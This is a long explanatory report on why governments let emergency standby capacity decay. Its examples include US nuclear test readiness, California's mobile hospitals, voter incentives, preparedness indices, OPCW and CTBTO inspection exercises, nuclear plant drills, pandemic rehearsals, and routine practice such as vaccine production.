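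The budget did not change to match the president's statements. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026) found no separate line for nuclear testing in NNSA's request for fiscal year 2027, its largest ever. The research and engineering programme that includes subcritical experiments would grow from $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). That could pay for more practice in the areas that a test shares with other work, but it does not guarantee money for containment design, old cable or the stored drilling rigs, which have to compete with the rest of NNSA's budget. House appropriators proposed giving NNSA's weapons programmes about $5.4 billion less than the agency had requested.

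Congress had declined to provide a much smaller sum a few years earlier. A Senate bill for fiscal year 2021 would have made $10 million available for projects to shorten the preparation time, while the House version would have banned spending on preparations for an explosive test. The final bill included neither provision (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

In December 2025 the armed services committees asked NNSA to brief them on what a full-scale test would cost and how long it would take to prepare. By July 2026 the Senate committee had directed NNSA to brief it again on test readiness. A 2008 law had already required a readiness report every two years that estimated the response time and assessed staff and equipment. The 2011 report met that requirement and described the vacancies, the ageing equipment and the changed assumptions, but a separate budget for test readiness did not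 return.

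## Why funders and overseers let capacity run down

In 2006 California bought three mobile hospitals for $18.3 million. Five years later it cut the $1.7 million a year that kept them ready to use, according to the Sacramento Bee's *CA's mobile hospitals losing funding, time* (2012). The saving helped that year's budget, while any harm would come only in a disaster, probably under a different governor. The state still owned all three hospitals, so a count of them would not have shown that they were less ready.

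Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year and the official who controls the budget stays for four years. The chance of no disaster in that time is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. An official who cuts the upkeep saves money every year and will probably leave before anyone needs the equipment.

### California's mobile hospitals

California bought its mobile hospitals for use after an earthquake or in a pandemic. Each had 200 beds, its own power supply, an operating room, intensive care and a laboratory. The yearly upkeep paid for fresh supplies and for a workforce that could put up a hospital in less than three days. Legislators from both parties still agreed to cut that funding. In *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011), a state legislator warned in the Los Angeles Times that neglected hospitals would be nearly useless in a disaster, because testing the equipment and updating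 the medicines would take too long.

California officials were trying to close a $26 billion deficit when they cut the upkeep of the state's unused emergency hospitals, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Lance Williams details California’s loss of COVID-19 medical supplies*. The upkeep was about $1.7 million, or one fifteen-thousandth of the deficit, but that was a large sum for the agency that looked after the hospitals. *Emergency Medical Services Authority*, a chapter of the California Governor's Budget (2011), shows that the agency had $2.8 million from the state's general fund for its own operations in 2010–11, so the cut equalled about 60% of that budget. The $5.6 million that the agency passed on in local grants stayed the same. Cutting the grants would have hurt organisations that were already using the money, while cutting the upkeep affected no current patients.

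The state found money for one more year. In March 2013 the agency's director told a Senate hearing that there was no plan to maintain the hospitals in the next fiscal year, according to the Idyllwild Town Crier's *State stores emergency mobile hospitals no funds available* (2013). The agency had already removed the only mobile hospital in Southern California to save money. By 2016 all three hospitals were near Sacramento in "delayed-deployment status", according to the California Legislature's *AB 1827* (2016), a bill to restore their funding.

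Repairs would have been cheap. The agency estimated that making all three hospitals ready for immediate use would cost $900,000, and that keeping two of them ready for a year would cost another $1.1 million. These figures come from a California Legislature (2016) analysis of a second bill, which would have provided the full $2 million. The Assembly passed that bill 80 to 0 in May, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2016). It went to a Senate budget committee in June and was still there when the session ended in November. AB 1827 failed in the same way. The hospitals had no declared opponents in the Assembly, but funding them required a new decision that the Senate never made.

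California still had the hospitals in 2020 but could no longer use them as planned. ASPR TRACIE's *Augmenting Rural Hospital Capacity in California* describes how officials split them up and sent the parts around the state. Hospitals under pressure received three to six tents each, which at times nearly doubled the space in their emergency departments. The state also had to buy beds, ventilators and oxygen equipment. In March the governor asked the federal government for two mobile hospitals and a naval hospital ship, as Becker, Ibarra and Lin reported for CalMatters.

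Even if the hospitals had been well maintained, they would have made only a small difference in the pandemic. They had 600 beds between them, and the governor was looking for nearly 70,000, according to KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Face Surge With Proven Fixes And Some Hail Marys*. They could have helped much more after an earthquake that destroyed one city's hospitals, when 600 beds within three days might have replaced much of the loss.

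### What voters reward

Politicians would have more reason to pay for upkeep if voters rewarded it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for such a reward in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They used data from counties across the country, apart from Alaska. For each county, they added up federal spending in the three years before an election. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and training for firefighters. They then estimated this equation:

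vote = county + year + *β*₁ × damage + *β*₂ × relief + *β*₃ × preparedness + *β*₄ × previous vote + error

Here "vote" is the share won by the president's party, and "damage" is the cost of natural disasters. Damage and spending are measured per person on a logarithmic scale, so that a few huge payments don't dominate the results. The county term removes lasting differences between counties, and the year term removes national swings. The values of *β*₂ and *β*₃ therefore show whether the president's party did unusually well where spending was unusually high.

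| | Relief | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985 to 2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Effect on the vote for the president's party | 0.77 percentage points more when spending rises from $1 to $10 per person | No clear effect |
| Effect on later disaster damage | No clear effect | About 0.1% less damage for each 1% rise in spending |

The president's party gained one vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Direct payments to individuals had this effect, but relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Voters did not clearly reward preparedness, even when a project was large or when a president started and finished it within one term. The federal government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election, but only 5 cents before the 2004 election.

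Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. Damage in the three years before an election averaged $47 billion, and preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles averaged $670 million. Raising that spending by 1% would cost $6.7 million and, by their estimate, prevent 0.105% of the damage, or $49.4 million:

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = $7.37 saved per dollar in one election cycle

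The protection lasts longer than one cycle, but it wears out, and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. They assumed 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, which together divide the value of the saving by about 1.48 for every four years between elections:

$7.37 ÷ 1.48 + $7.37 ÷ 1.48² + $7.37 ÷ 1.48³ + … = about $15

This is an average, and Healy and Malhotra expect the next dollar to save less, because governments probably do the most urgent projects first. The average may also be too high. The calculation applies the percentage reduction to damage across the whole country, but only 35% of the county records show any preparedness spending, and a 1% increase would add nothing in the rest.

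A bigger problem with applying the $15 figure to standby capacity is that Healy and Malhotra found no clear effect on damage when they looked separately at spending meant to improve emergency response, such as training. The savings seem to come from other kinds of preparedness, such as flood control. Training may still be useful, since trained crews may save lives without reducing property damage. But the result gives no basis for claiming that a dollar spent on inspectors saves $15.

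*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% wanted the opposite. The respondents also rated hypothetical governors who were running for re-election. Increasing spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as increasing spending on relief, even though the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, again found a strong preference for prevention.

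Both findings could be right. Survey respondents had just read what the governor spent, but few real voters hear about a well-maintained warehouse. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation and cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If so, the voters' preference does little to protect a budget, because politicians don't expect a reward for acting on it.

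Interest in preparation can also fade quickly. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The two questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller, but Healy and Malhotra take the drop as a sign that even Katrina raised interest only temporarily.

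Making preparation more visible may help. In the late 1990s the federal emergency agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for a programme called Project Impact, which involved local businesses and community leaders. In 2000 the Democrats, then the president's party, did slightly better in the counties where these communities were than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The programme had reportedly helped to limit the earthquake's damage.

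### Counting what is easy to count

A legislature or auditor can notice a decline only if the reports it receives show whether equipment and written plans would work, which is much harder to find out than how many there are. In early 2020 President Trump repeatedly said that the federal government had 10,000 ventilators in reserve. The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reported that it had another 2,109 that hospitals could not use. The maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer, and a dispute had delayed the new contractor. A count of ventilators owned would have included the unusable ones.

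The Global Health Security Index has a similar problem on a larger scale. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019 to compare how well 195 countries could prevent and handle epidemics. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 points out of 100, but went on to report more COVID-19 cases and deaths than any other country.

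One country's result proves little, so researchers compared preparedness scores and outcomes across many countries. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) studied members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, and found that the index did not predict those countries' responses. *Pandemic preparedness indicators associated with better early performance* found that countries with higher scores had fewer cases and deaths, but only for the first eight weeks after their first case. For the Global Health Security Index, the link also held only in countries with fewer than 69.4 million people.

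The eight-week result is more encouraging for standby capacity than it may sound, because emergency teams and supplies are supposed to help most at the start, before a government has had time to build anything new. Countries that scored better on staff for pandemic preparedness also had fewer cases and deaths. But these are correlations, and countries that prepare well may differ in other ways that helped them.

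The index's creators replied in *The U.S. and COVID-19* that ranking first did not mean the United States was ready. Their main finding in 2019 was that no country was fully prepared. In a later article in the medical journal JAMA, summarised on the GHS Index website, they acknowledged that the index had not anticipated poor responses from high-scoring countries, and suggested that a few important factors on which the United States had scored badly might explain its response. Think Global Health adds that such measures were not designed to predict health outcomes.

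This is a reasonable defence of the index as a list of gaps. The number of deaths also depends on the age of the population and on decisions that leaders make during the pandemic. But if a few weaknesses can ruin a response, an average is a poor way to summarise readiness. A hypothetical country that scores 95 in five equally weighted categories and 25 in the sixth would average 83.3, almost the same as the United States, but it would get 25 under the US Army's rule of rating a unit by its lowest score.

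Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer note in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that some people want a fundamental rethink of how to measure preparedness. Standby capacity can be measured more directly by giving the order in a realistic test and timing the response.

### When decline makes sense

Some capacity is not worth keeping ready. As of early 2012, no catastrophe in California had required the state's mobile hospitals, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. Maintaining them from 2011 to 2016 would have cost about $8.6 million, while the agency in charge of them thought it could repair five years of neglect for $900,000. Storing the hospitals without maintenance was much cheaper, provided the state could count on enough warning to make the repairs.

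The same reasoning justified letting roads at the nuclear test site deteriorate. A threat may also fade, as Iraq's weapons programmes had by the time the Security Council closed its inspectorate. Politics does not always lead to too little preparation. Healy and Malhotra say they do not know the best balance between preparedness and relief, and they suspect that the United States may focus too much on airline security, which passengers can see.

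A pandemic might give California weeks to repair its equipment, but an earthquake gives almost no warning. The state had bought the hospitals for both, so it needed at least some of them ready for an earthquake. It could have kept one ready and stored the other two. At the agency's 2016 prices, that would have cost roughly $550,000 a year, about a third of the upkeep the state had cut.

The low repair estimate also has limits, because the equipment kept ageing after 2016 and a repair budget does not guarantee that anyone still knows how to assemble a hospital. A government that chooses to let emergency capacity lapse should write down the new response time and how much warning it expects to have. Legislators could tell from the term "delayed-deployment status" that the hospitals would be slow to deploy, but not how long deployment would take.

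### Budget and audit safeguards

A separate budget line shows how much a government spends on readiness and makes it harder for managers to move the money elsewhere. American nuclear test readiness has had no separate line since fiscal year 2010. But a separate line also makes the money easier for a legislature to cut when it wants to spend less. California cut the hospitals' upkeep, which was a single budget item that anyone looking for savings could find.

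Multi-year funds spare an agency from arguing for the same money every year. Voters seem willing to approve them, at least for construction. Gilens and colleagues found 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Of these, 82% passed, compared with about 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters. Many of the 11 paid for physical works such as dams and flood control. There is less evidence that voters would approve years of salaries for inspectors who have no inspections to do.

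Secure funding alone does not preserve capacity. The UN inspectorate for Iraq had a fixed share of oil revenue but still lost experts after 2003. In New Orleans, work on the levees began after a hurricane in 1965. Completion was due in 1978 but slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

Automatic replenishment keeps upkeep going when nobody acts. California's Assembly voted unanimously for the hospitals, but they got nothing because the Senate committee let the bill die. If the law had renewed the upkeep automatically, the hospitals would have stayed ready despite the committee's inaction. A standing order for masks would have worked similarly after 2009. Both examples are hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence than results from a programme that had tried automatic replenishment. An automatic rule could also keep paying for equipment that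 nobody needs any more, so it should include a date for reviewing what to buy. A legislature short of money could still repeal it.

Outside audits of measured response time have the best record of finding problems. The 2019 sealift exercise showed how far the fleet fell short of its target, and Germany's 2020 warning test revealed sirens that did not sound. The auditor would have to keep the task and conditions the same each time, unlike in the nuclear test estimates, where they varied. For the example order, the auditor would compare the measured time with the eight-day standard.

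But an audit does not pay for repairs. The 2011 report on nuclear test readiness, for example, did not bring back the separate budget. One untested option is to link the audit to a reserve fund. If the response to the example order took longer than eight days, the fund would release money for repairs without another vote. The auditor would time the response again after the repairs.

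## Exercises and drills: what they preserve, miss and cost

Emergency exercises range from a day for a few officials to five weeks in the desert for 200 people with 150 tonnes of equipment. Small exercises let people practise decisions or single skills. Only large ones show whether people and equipment would arrive on time and work together, and these can be years apart. The weaknesses an exercise reveals must still be fixed afterwards. Britain and the United States both rehearsed an influenza pandemic shortly before COVID-19 and left most of the problems they found unsolved.

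### From tabletop to surprise call-out

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their decisions in an invented emergency. In a drill, people practise one operation, such as setting up a laboratory. In a functional exercise, staff respond in real time from their real control rooms, but the field crews are simulated. In a full-scale exercise, people and equipment travel and carry out the task. The organisers may announce it in advance or call everyone out by surprise.

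| Type | What it practises | What it leaves untouched | Staff time and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Legal powers, the decision chain, contacts | Hands-on skills, equipment, travel | Tens of person-days, nearly all salaries |
| Drill | One skill and the equipment for it | Decisions, coordination between teams | A few people for anything from an hour to a week |
| Functional | Decisions under time pressure, communications | Fieldwork, transport, the state of the equipment | Hundreds or thousands of person-days |
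| Full-scale, announced | Almost every part together, including transport | Surprise, and steps that are too dangerous or expensive | Thousands of person-days and millions of dollars for the largest |
| Full-scale, unannounced | The same, plus who and what is available on an ordinary day | Steps that are too dangerous or expensive | The same, plus disruption to normal work |

Suppose one planner spends six weeks writing a tabletop exercise and 20 officials spend a day on it. That takes 50 person-days, or $30,000 at an assumed $600 per person-day. For the example order, the exercise could show that two ministries each expect the other to sign. A drill would show within an hour that half the power meters have flat batteries, but the tabletop exercise would not.

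Advance notice makes an exercise easier to organise and to pass. Managers can cancel leave, charge the batteries and send their best people, so the result shows what the organisation can do at its best. A surprise exercise can still be easy, however. The six American reserve ships activated without notice in 1993 had just been repaired. The government would have learned more about the rest of the fleet by choosing ships at random.

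### Chemical weapons inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets any member country demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would carry it out. As of July 2025, no member had ever requested one of these challenge inspections, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No member had used the convention's procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack either. Members have instead asked for ad hoc missions in Syria, Britain and elsewhere.

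The inspectors mostly rehearse the parts of a challenge inspection separately. In December 2024, ten people in the Czech Republic practised setting up a mobile laboratory and analysing samples in it. In April 2025, 18 inspectors took a course on diplomatic negotiation, with role-playing, because a real inspection would involve arguing about access. In the most realistic training, held in Slovakia in May 2025, 13 inspectors worked through complex scenarios with real chemical warfare agents, scouting the site, taking samples and recording who had handled them.

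Training and exercises take a lot of staff time. The OPCW's 2022 update reports 29 training events and exercises in about a year, totaling 1,634 participant-days. That averages 56 participant-days per event, and the total is equivalent to more than seven people working full time for a year.

Rehearsals of a whole inspection are much harder to fit in. COVID-19 disrupted the field exercises planned for 2021. Money, staff availability and competing missions then affected those planned for 2022 and 2023. The 2024 update reports no exercises in the preceding year and says tabletop exercises were planned for the autumn. The 2025 edition lists a 16-person workshop that December, but no tabletop exercise.

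Still, the updates from 2023 to 2025 each conclude that the OPCW maintained its readiness. They give no measured response time for a challenge inspection, so member governments have to take this conclusion largely on trust. It may be true of individual skills, which the courses cover well, and the missions in Syria and elsewhere gave inspectors experience that no course could.

Some of the most likely delays are outside the inspectors' control. Members are supposed to arrange visas, entry points and radio frequencies in advance, so that a team can travel and communicate immediately. In 2025, 51 of the 193 members had still not named an entry point, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies, down from 111 in 2022. At that rate, the remaining members would take about 80 years to provide it. More training for inspectors would not help, but a tabletop exercise that included foreign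 ministries might prompt a few members to supply the missing information.

The OPCW also limits inspectors to seven years in the job. Even if nobody resigned early, a stable workforce would lose about 14% of its inspectors in an average year. The 2023 update warned that a considerable number of experienced inspectors would reach the limit that October, and that fewer candidates had worked with chemical weapons. Since late 2022, the OPCW's members have allowed it to rehire former inspectors, which it says has noticeably helped.

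### Rehearsing for a treaty that is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has no power to carry out a real inspection until its treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of those ratifications were missing in October 2026, according to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026), one more than in 2014 because Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

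The treaty's negotiators expected inspections to be rare, so they decided against a permanent inspectorate. The organisation would instead assemble a team of up to 40 from a roster of trained people. Until the treaty is in force, the organisation is training stand-ins nominated by signatory countries.

The team would have to move quickly because the evidence disappears. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can seep out after an underground explosion, has a half-life of 5.24 days. The share left after *t* days is:

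share left = 0.5^(*t* ÷ 5.24)

After 10 days, 27% of the gas remains. If assembling the team took another 30 days, only 0.5% would remain. Argon-37, another telltale gas, has a half-life of 35 days, so 45% of it would remain after 40 days. A late team could still find something, but it would have lost some of its best evidence.

The first large rehearsal took place in September 2008 at Semipalatinsk, a former Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Forty inspectors investigated a suspicious tremor in the fictional country of Arcania. Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections* describes a month-long simulation with 200 participants and observers, 50 tons of equipment and about 6,000 person-days in the field. The Acronym Institute counted 185 people, with 39 on the inspection team.

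The scientific instruments mostly worked well. Seismic sensors even picked up small explosions, equivalent to a few kilograms of dynamite, that local people had apparently set off. The weather and the power supply caused more trouble. Wind, rain and cold delayed the first survey flight by several days, and modern generators repeatedly had trouble running on the local diesel, while the rugged Kazakh ones kept working.

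The exercise also exposed gaps in the rules. Experts playing Arcania's officials argued with the inspectors about whether Arcania could comment on their report before it went to headquarters in Vienna. Nobody was sure what to do with information that the inspectors gathered by accident and that fell outside their mandate. When Arcania restricted access around a sensitive site, the team leader threatened to pack up, and the two sides settled on an extra flight over it. These disputes were useful because a real host would look for the same ambiguities. In a rehearsal of the example order, someone should play a company lawyer who wants to keep the inspectors out.

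The inspectors could not practise some steps. Drilling for proof of an explosion would have cost several million dollars per hole. The Kazakh hosts did not allow soil samples, and inspectors could collect air samples but not analyse them, so the organisers invented the results. The organisers shortened the inspection to 23 days, although the treaty allows up to 130, so the exercise could not show whether a team would still be working well in its fourth month.

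The second large exercise took place beside the Dead Sea in Jordan in November and December 2014. Mackby (2015), in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*, reports that the inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques in the treaty to search 1,000 square kilometres. The organisation packed and sent off 431 pieces of equipment, weighing 150 tonnes, within six days. The inspectors narrowed 29 areas of interest to a few and found radioactive xenon and argon at an old quarry.

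The exercise still had weaknesses. Peter Sankey, a British scientist who had helped write the scenario, saw "dramatic progress" since 2008 but wanted the team to upload and process its data faster. The team lost some data because rodents chewed through cables almost every day. At one site the cap of a pipe came off in an inspector's hand, and the host threatened to bar the team from returning. The host's side also had only about 25 people, fewer than a real government would send.

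The six-day departure overstates readiness because it followed four years of preparation, according to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014). CTBTO's *High-level group observes IFE14's field activities* (2014) describes smaller exercises in Austria and Hungary and field tests in Jordan itself as part of that preparation. The organisation's head concluded that trying to hide a nuclear explosion was "absolutely hopeless", but an exercise cannot show this when its planners have made sure there is something to find. Mackby also notes that a fully contained explosion might leak no gas, though that would be unusual.

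The third large exercise came 12 years later. Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) lists dates of 10 October to 20 November 2026, about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment. The inspectors had to search about 900 square kilometres (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026). As in Kazakhstan, they worked partly with invented data. The CTBTO set aside the whole of 2009 to evaluate the first exercise, so the full lessons from Namibia may not be available until late 2027.

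Such a long gap makes it harder to pass on experience. If 15% of the participants in Jordan had left the work each year, 38% would have remained after six years, but only 14% after 12. Most participants in Namibia would then have been taking part for the first time. They would have had written lessons from Jordan and smaller courses in between, but few colleagues who remembered how the team had worked.

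### Graded exercises at American nuclear power plants

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, federal rules made emergency exercises a condition of running a nuclear power plant in the United States. Each plant must hold a graded exercise with state and local authorities every two years and run smaller drills in between. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grades the plant's staff, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) grades the response outside the plant, such as warning the public and preparing an evacuation.

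The standards are specific enough that a plant can fail them. Once the signs of an emergency appear, plant staff have 15 minutes to classify and declare it, then another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The NRC tracks these decisions across drills, exercises and real events, and expects staff to get at least 90% of them right over two years. It also expects at least 80% of key emergency staff to have taken part in a drill or similar event in that time. Inspectors look more closely at any plant that falls below either threshold.

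Failure outside the plant has consequences too. FEMA issues a Level 1 finding, its most serious category, when a problem could stop authorities from protecting the public adequately. The authorities have to correct the problem within about four months, often by repeating part of the exercise. If the NRC decides that emergency preparations no longer give reasonable assurance of protecting the public, and nobody corrects the deficiencies within four months, it must consider shutting down the reactor.

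A failed emergency exercise helped keep the newly built Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island from ever operating commercially. In 1988 an NRC licensing board ruled that the exercise, held two years earlier, had revealed fundamental flaws in the emergency plan. The state and county also opposed the plant and had refused to cooperate with emergency planning.

Regular exercises can also become predictable. For years, many scenarios ended in a large release of radiation, partly so that every team had something to do. The NRC worried that staff were learning to expect one, and in 2011 it required more variety over an eight-year cycle. Plants now also have to rehearse an armed attack and an accident that releases little or no radiation.

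FEMA's programme costs somewhat more than $30 million a year for about 54 sites, or roughly $600,000 per site each year and $1.2 million per site over each two-year cycle. These figures are only a rough guide to the price of one exercise, because they include other work, such as reviewing emergency plans, and leave out the time of plant staff, state officials and volunteers. FEMA recovers the programme's cost through fees charged to the plants' owners, so a legislature gains little by cutting it.

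### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

In October 2016, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic in Britain. If everyone attended throughout, the exercise used about 2,850 person-days. Public Health England's report drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. It also found that organisations did not fully understand each other's plans and that social care would struggle to take patients discharged from hospitals.

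Britain then had more than three years before COVID-19 arrived. The government set up a board to oversee the work, and officials drafted emergency legislation that later helped them write the Coronavirus Act 2020 quickly. But preparing for a possible no-deal Brexit took priority. The board did not meet for about a year from late 2018, and more than half the staff of the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit moved to Brexit work. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry heard that officials had fully acted on only eight of the 22 lessons by June 2020.

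The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when the virus was already widespread, so nobody practised containing a new disease with tests, contact tracing and border controls. Implementing all 22 lessons would have helped hospitals and care homes more than it would have helped with early containment.

The United States held a similar rehearsal, called Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals. In the scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China, made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Participants were unsure whether the health department or FEMA was in charge, and states did not know how to request supplies properly. The health department lacked money and clear powers, and American factories could not make enough protective equipment.

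The first confirmed American case of COVID-19 came about five months after the final part of the exercise, and the health department dated its final report January 2020. In September 2019 the president ordered work on better influenza vaccines, which was relevant but did not address masks or the confusion over who was in charge.

Five months was too short to rebuild the supply of masks, which took about seven months even with emergency money. It was long enough to choose a lead agency, which mainly needed a decision from the White House. A lack of money therefore explains only some of the failures to act. Neither exercise had a deadline like the four-month one for nuclear plants, and no organisation lost a licence or a budget for failing to act fully on a lesson.

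### Do exercises improve real performance?

Exercises probably improve performance, but the evidence is weaker than their popularity suggests. In 2017 Elena Skryabina and colleagues at Public Health England and King's College London published a scoping review of research on emergency exercises in health care. Participants generally felt more knowledgeable and better prepared afterward, and exercises often revealed gaps in plans. However, most of the studies relied on participants' self-reports, usually collected soon after the exercise, and few studied participants in a real emergency.

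Such ratings are a poor substitute for a test because people can misjudge their own skill, as the American pilots did. People also tend to feel more confident after a day working on a problem with helpful colleagues, whether or not they would do better next time. The gap in the research exists partly because emergencies are rare and differ from each other, and because it would be difficult to deny half of a country's hospitals any exercises for a study.

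Skryabina and colleagues surveyed and interviewed health workers who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017. Those who had taken part in exercises beforehand reported feeling better prepared. This evidence is more relevant because it comes from a real emergency, but it still relies on the workers' own judgement.

The emergency services coordinated poorly that night. A year earlier, an exercise called Winchester Accord had simulated a terrorist attack at a nearby shopping centre. It showed that the police officer in charge of the initial response could become overloaded and fail to keep the fire service informed. The same thing happened after the bombing, and firefighters took more than two hours to reach the arena. The public inquiry criticised the police for not acting on the exercise's findings.

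Exercises have a stronger record of finding faults than of improving performance. The generator failures in Kazakhstan, for example, were observed directly rather than reported in a questionnaire. Showing improvement would require a timed repeat of the exercise after the repairs. The nuclear plants' 15-minute deadlines come closest to this, but they cover only the first steps of a response.

### What exercises have cost

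Published costs are scarce and cover different things. The exercise in Kazakhstan cost the CTBTO about $6 million, and the European Union contributed around $900,000 more. Over 6,000 person-days, that comes to about $1,150 per person per day. *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* (Kimball, 2014) gives an estimate of $10.3 million for the exercise in Jordan, including equipment and services donated by governments. An inspector in Jordan told Mackby that nobody was receiving extra pay, so employers may have covered many of the salaries, in which case the true cost was higher.

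The Independent put the CTBTO's yearly budget at $130 million around the time of the Jordan exercise. The exercise cost about 8% of that. Holding one that size every six years would cost an average of $1.7 million a year, or 1.3% of the budget. Holding one every 12 years instead would save about $860,000 a year, which seems little for an organisation that has no real inspections to learn from.

The table does not adjust for inflation and assumes an exchange rate of 17 Namibian dollars to the US dollar. The daily costs for Jordan and Namibia are minimums because they count everyone as present every day.

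| Exercise | Total cost | Participants | Per participant | Per person-day | What the total leaves out or adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 2008 | $6.9 million | 200 | $34,500 | $1,150 | Leaves out equipment from eight countries |
| Jordan, 2014 | $10.3 million | 200 | $51,500 | At least $1,390 | Includes donated equipment and services |
| Namibia, 2026 | N$150 million (about $8.8 million) | 250 | About $35,000 | At least $840 | Press figure, published as the search began |
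| American nuclear plant, two-year cycle | About $1.2 million in FEMA fees | Varies by site | No published figure | No published figure | Adds plan reviews, leaves out plant and local staff time |

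## Routine work, reserves and standby contracts

Large exercises can be years apart. Between them, a government can give its staff ordinary work that uses the same skills, sign up people who do similar work for other employers, or pay a company to keep a plant ready. These arrangements can be cheap because someone else regularly uses the people or equipment. The US government tried to keep vaccine plants ready without enough regular work, and during COVID-19 one of them spoiled hundreds of millions of doses.

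### How much of the job is already practice

Routine use is everyday work that exercises the skills and equipment an emergency would need. A simple way to measure it is to list the skills the emergency task requires and count how many the staff already use:

coverage = required skills that daily work exercises often enough ÷ all required skills

A skill that needs practice every three months doesn't count as covered if staff last used it two years ago.

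Suppose the example order requires ten skills and the agency's daily work covers eight of them, including testing models and reading company records. Coverage is 80%, which sounds good. The other two skills are fitting power meters, which inspectors could relearn in five days, and dealing with a company that refuses to let them in, which would take a 30-day course. Different inspectors can take the two courses at the same time, while officials serve the order. The response time is then:

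30 days of training + 2 to reach the sites and fit the meters + 5 to take and check measurements = 37 days

The agency can raise coverage to 90% by adding either meter-fitting to its daily work or regular practice with refusals. Adding meter-fitting leaves the response time at 37 days, while practising refusals cuts it to 12. The coverage percentage is therefore only useful alongside the time it would take to restore the slowest uncovered skill.

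The US military uses a related measure for its surgeons, who prepare for war partly by operating on ordinary patients. They earn points for certain operations and must reach a threshold to count as ready. *Practice patterns of hepatobiliary surgery within the military* cites a finding that the number of qualifying operations at military hospitals fell by 25% from 2015 to 2019, so fewer general surgeons reached the threshold. Military hospitals were also sending more of the relevant cases to outside specialists. *Changes in Surgical Volume in Military Medical Treatment Facilities* (Schoenfeld, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports that the surgeons' readiness measure dropped by another 36% during COVID-19. The drop was larger for some operations, such as 61% for aneurysm repair. These figures measure how much surgeons practiced, so they don't show how much worse anyone became at operating.

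### Seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccine

Vaccine companies make a new batch of seasonal influenza vaccine every year, and in a pandemic the same plants and staff would switch to the pandemic strain. Marsden and Mazur (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, put the world's capacity at 1.53 billion seasonal doses a year. These plants could make 4.13 billion to 8.26 billion doses of pandemic vaccine within 12 months, according to CIDRAP's *Global season flu vaccine production stable since 2019*. The pandemic figures are higher partly because a pandemic dose needs to cover only one strain, while a seasonal dose covers three or four.

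People would probably need two doses of vaccine against H5N1, the bird flu virus that has spread among American dairy cows, so a year's production would protect between 2.1 and 4.1 billion people, roughly a quarter to a half of the world. Marsden works for the vaccine maker Sanofi, which would gain from higher sales of seasonal flu vaccine, but the capacity figures come from a World Health Organization (WHO) survey.

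Regular vaccination may also give health services practice in reaching adults. A year after the first COVID-19 vaccines, countries with influenza vaccination programmes had vaccinated 47% of their people on average, compared with 22% elsewhere. These countries also tend to be richer, so the programmes probably explain only part of the gap.

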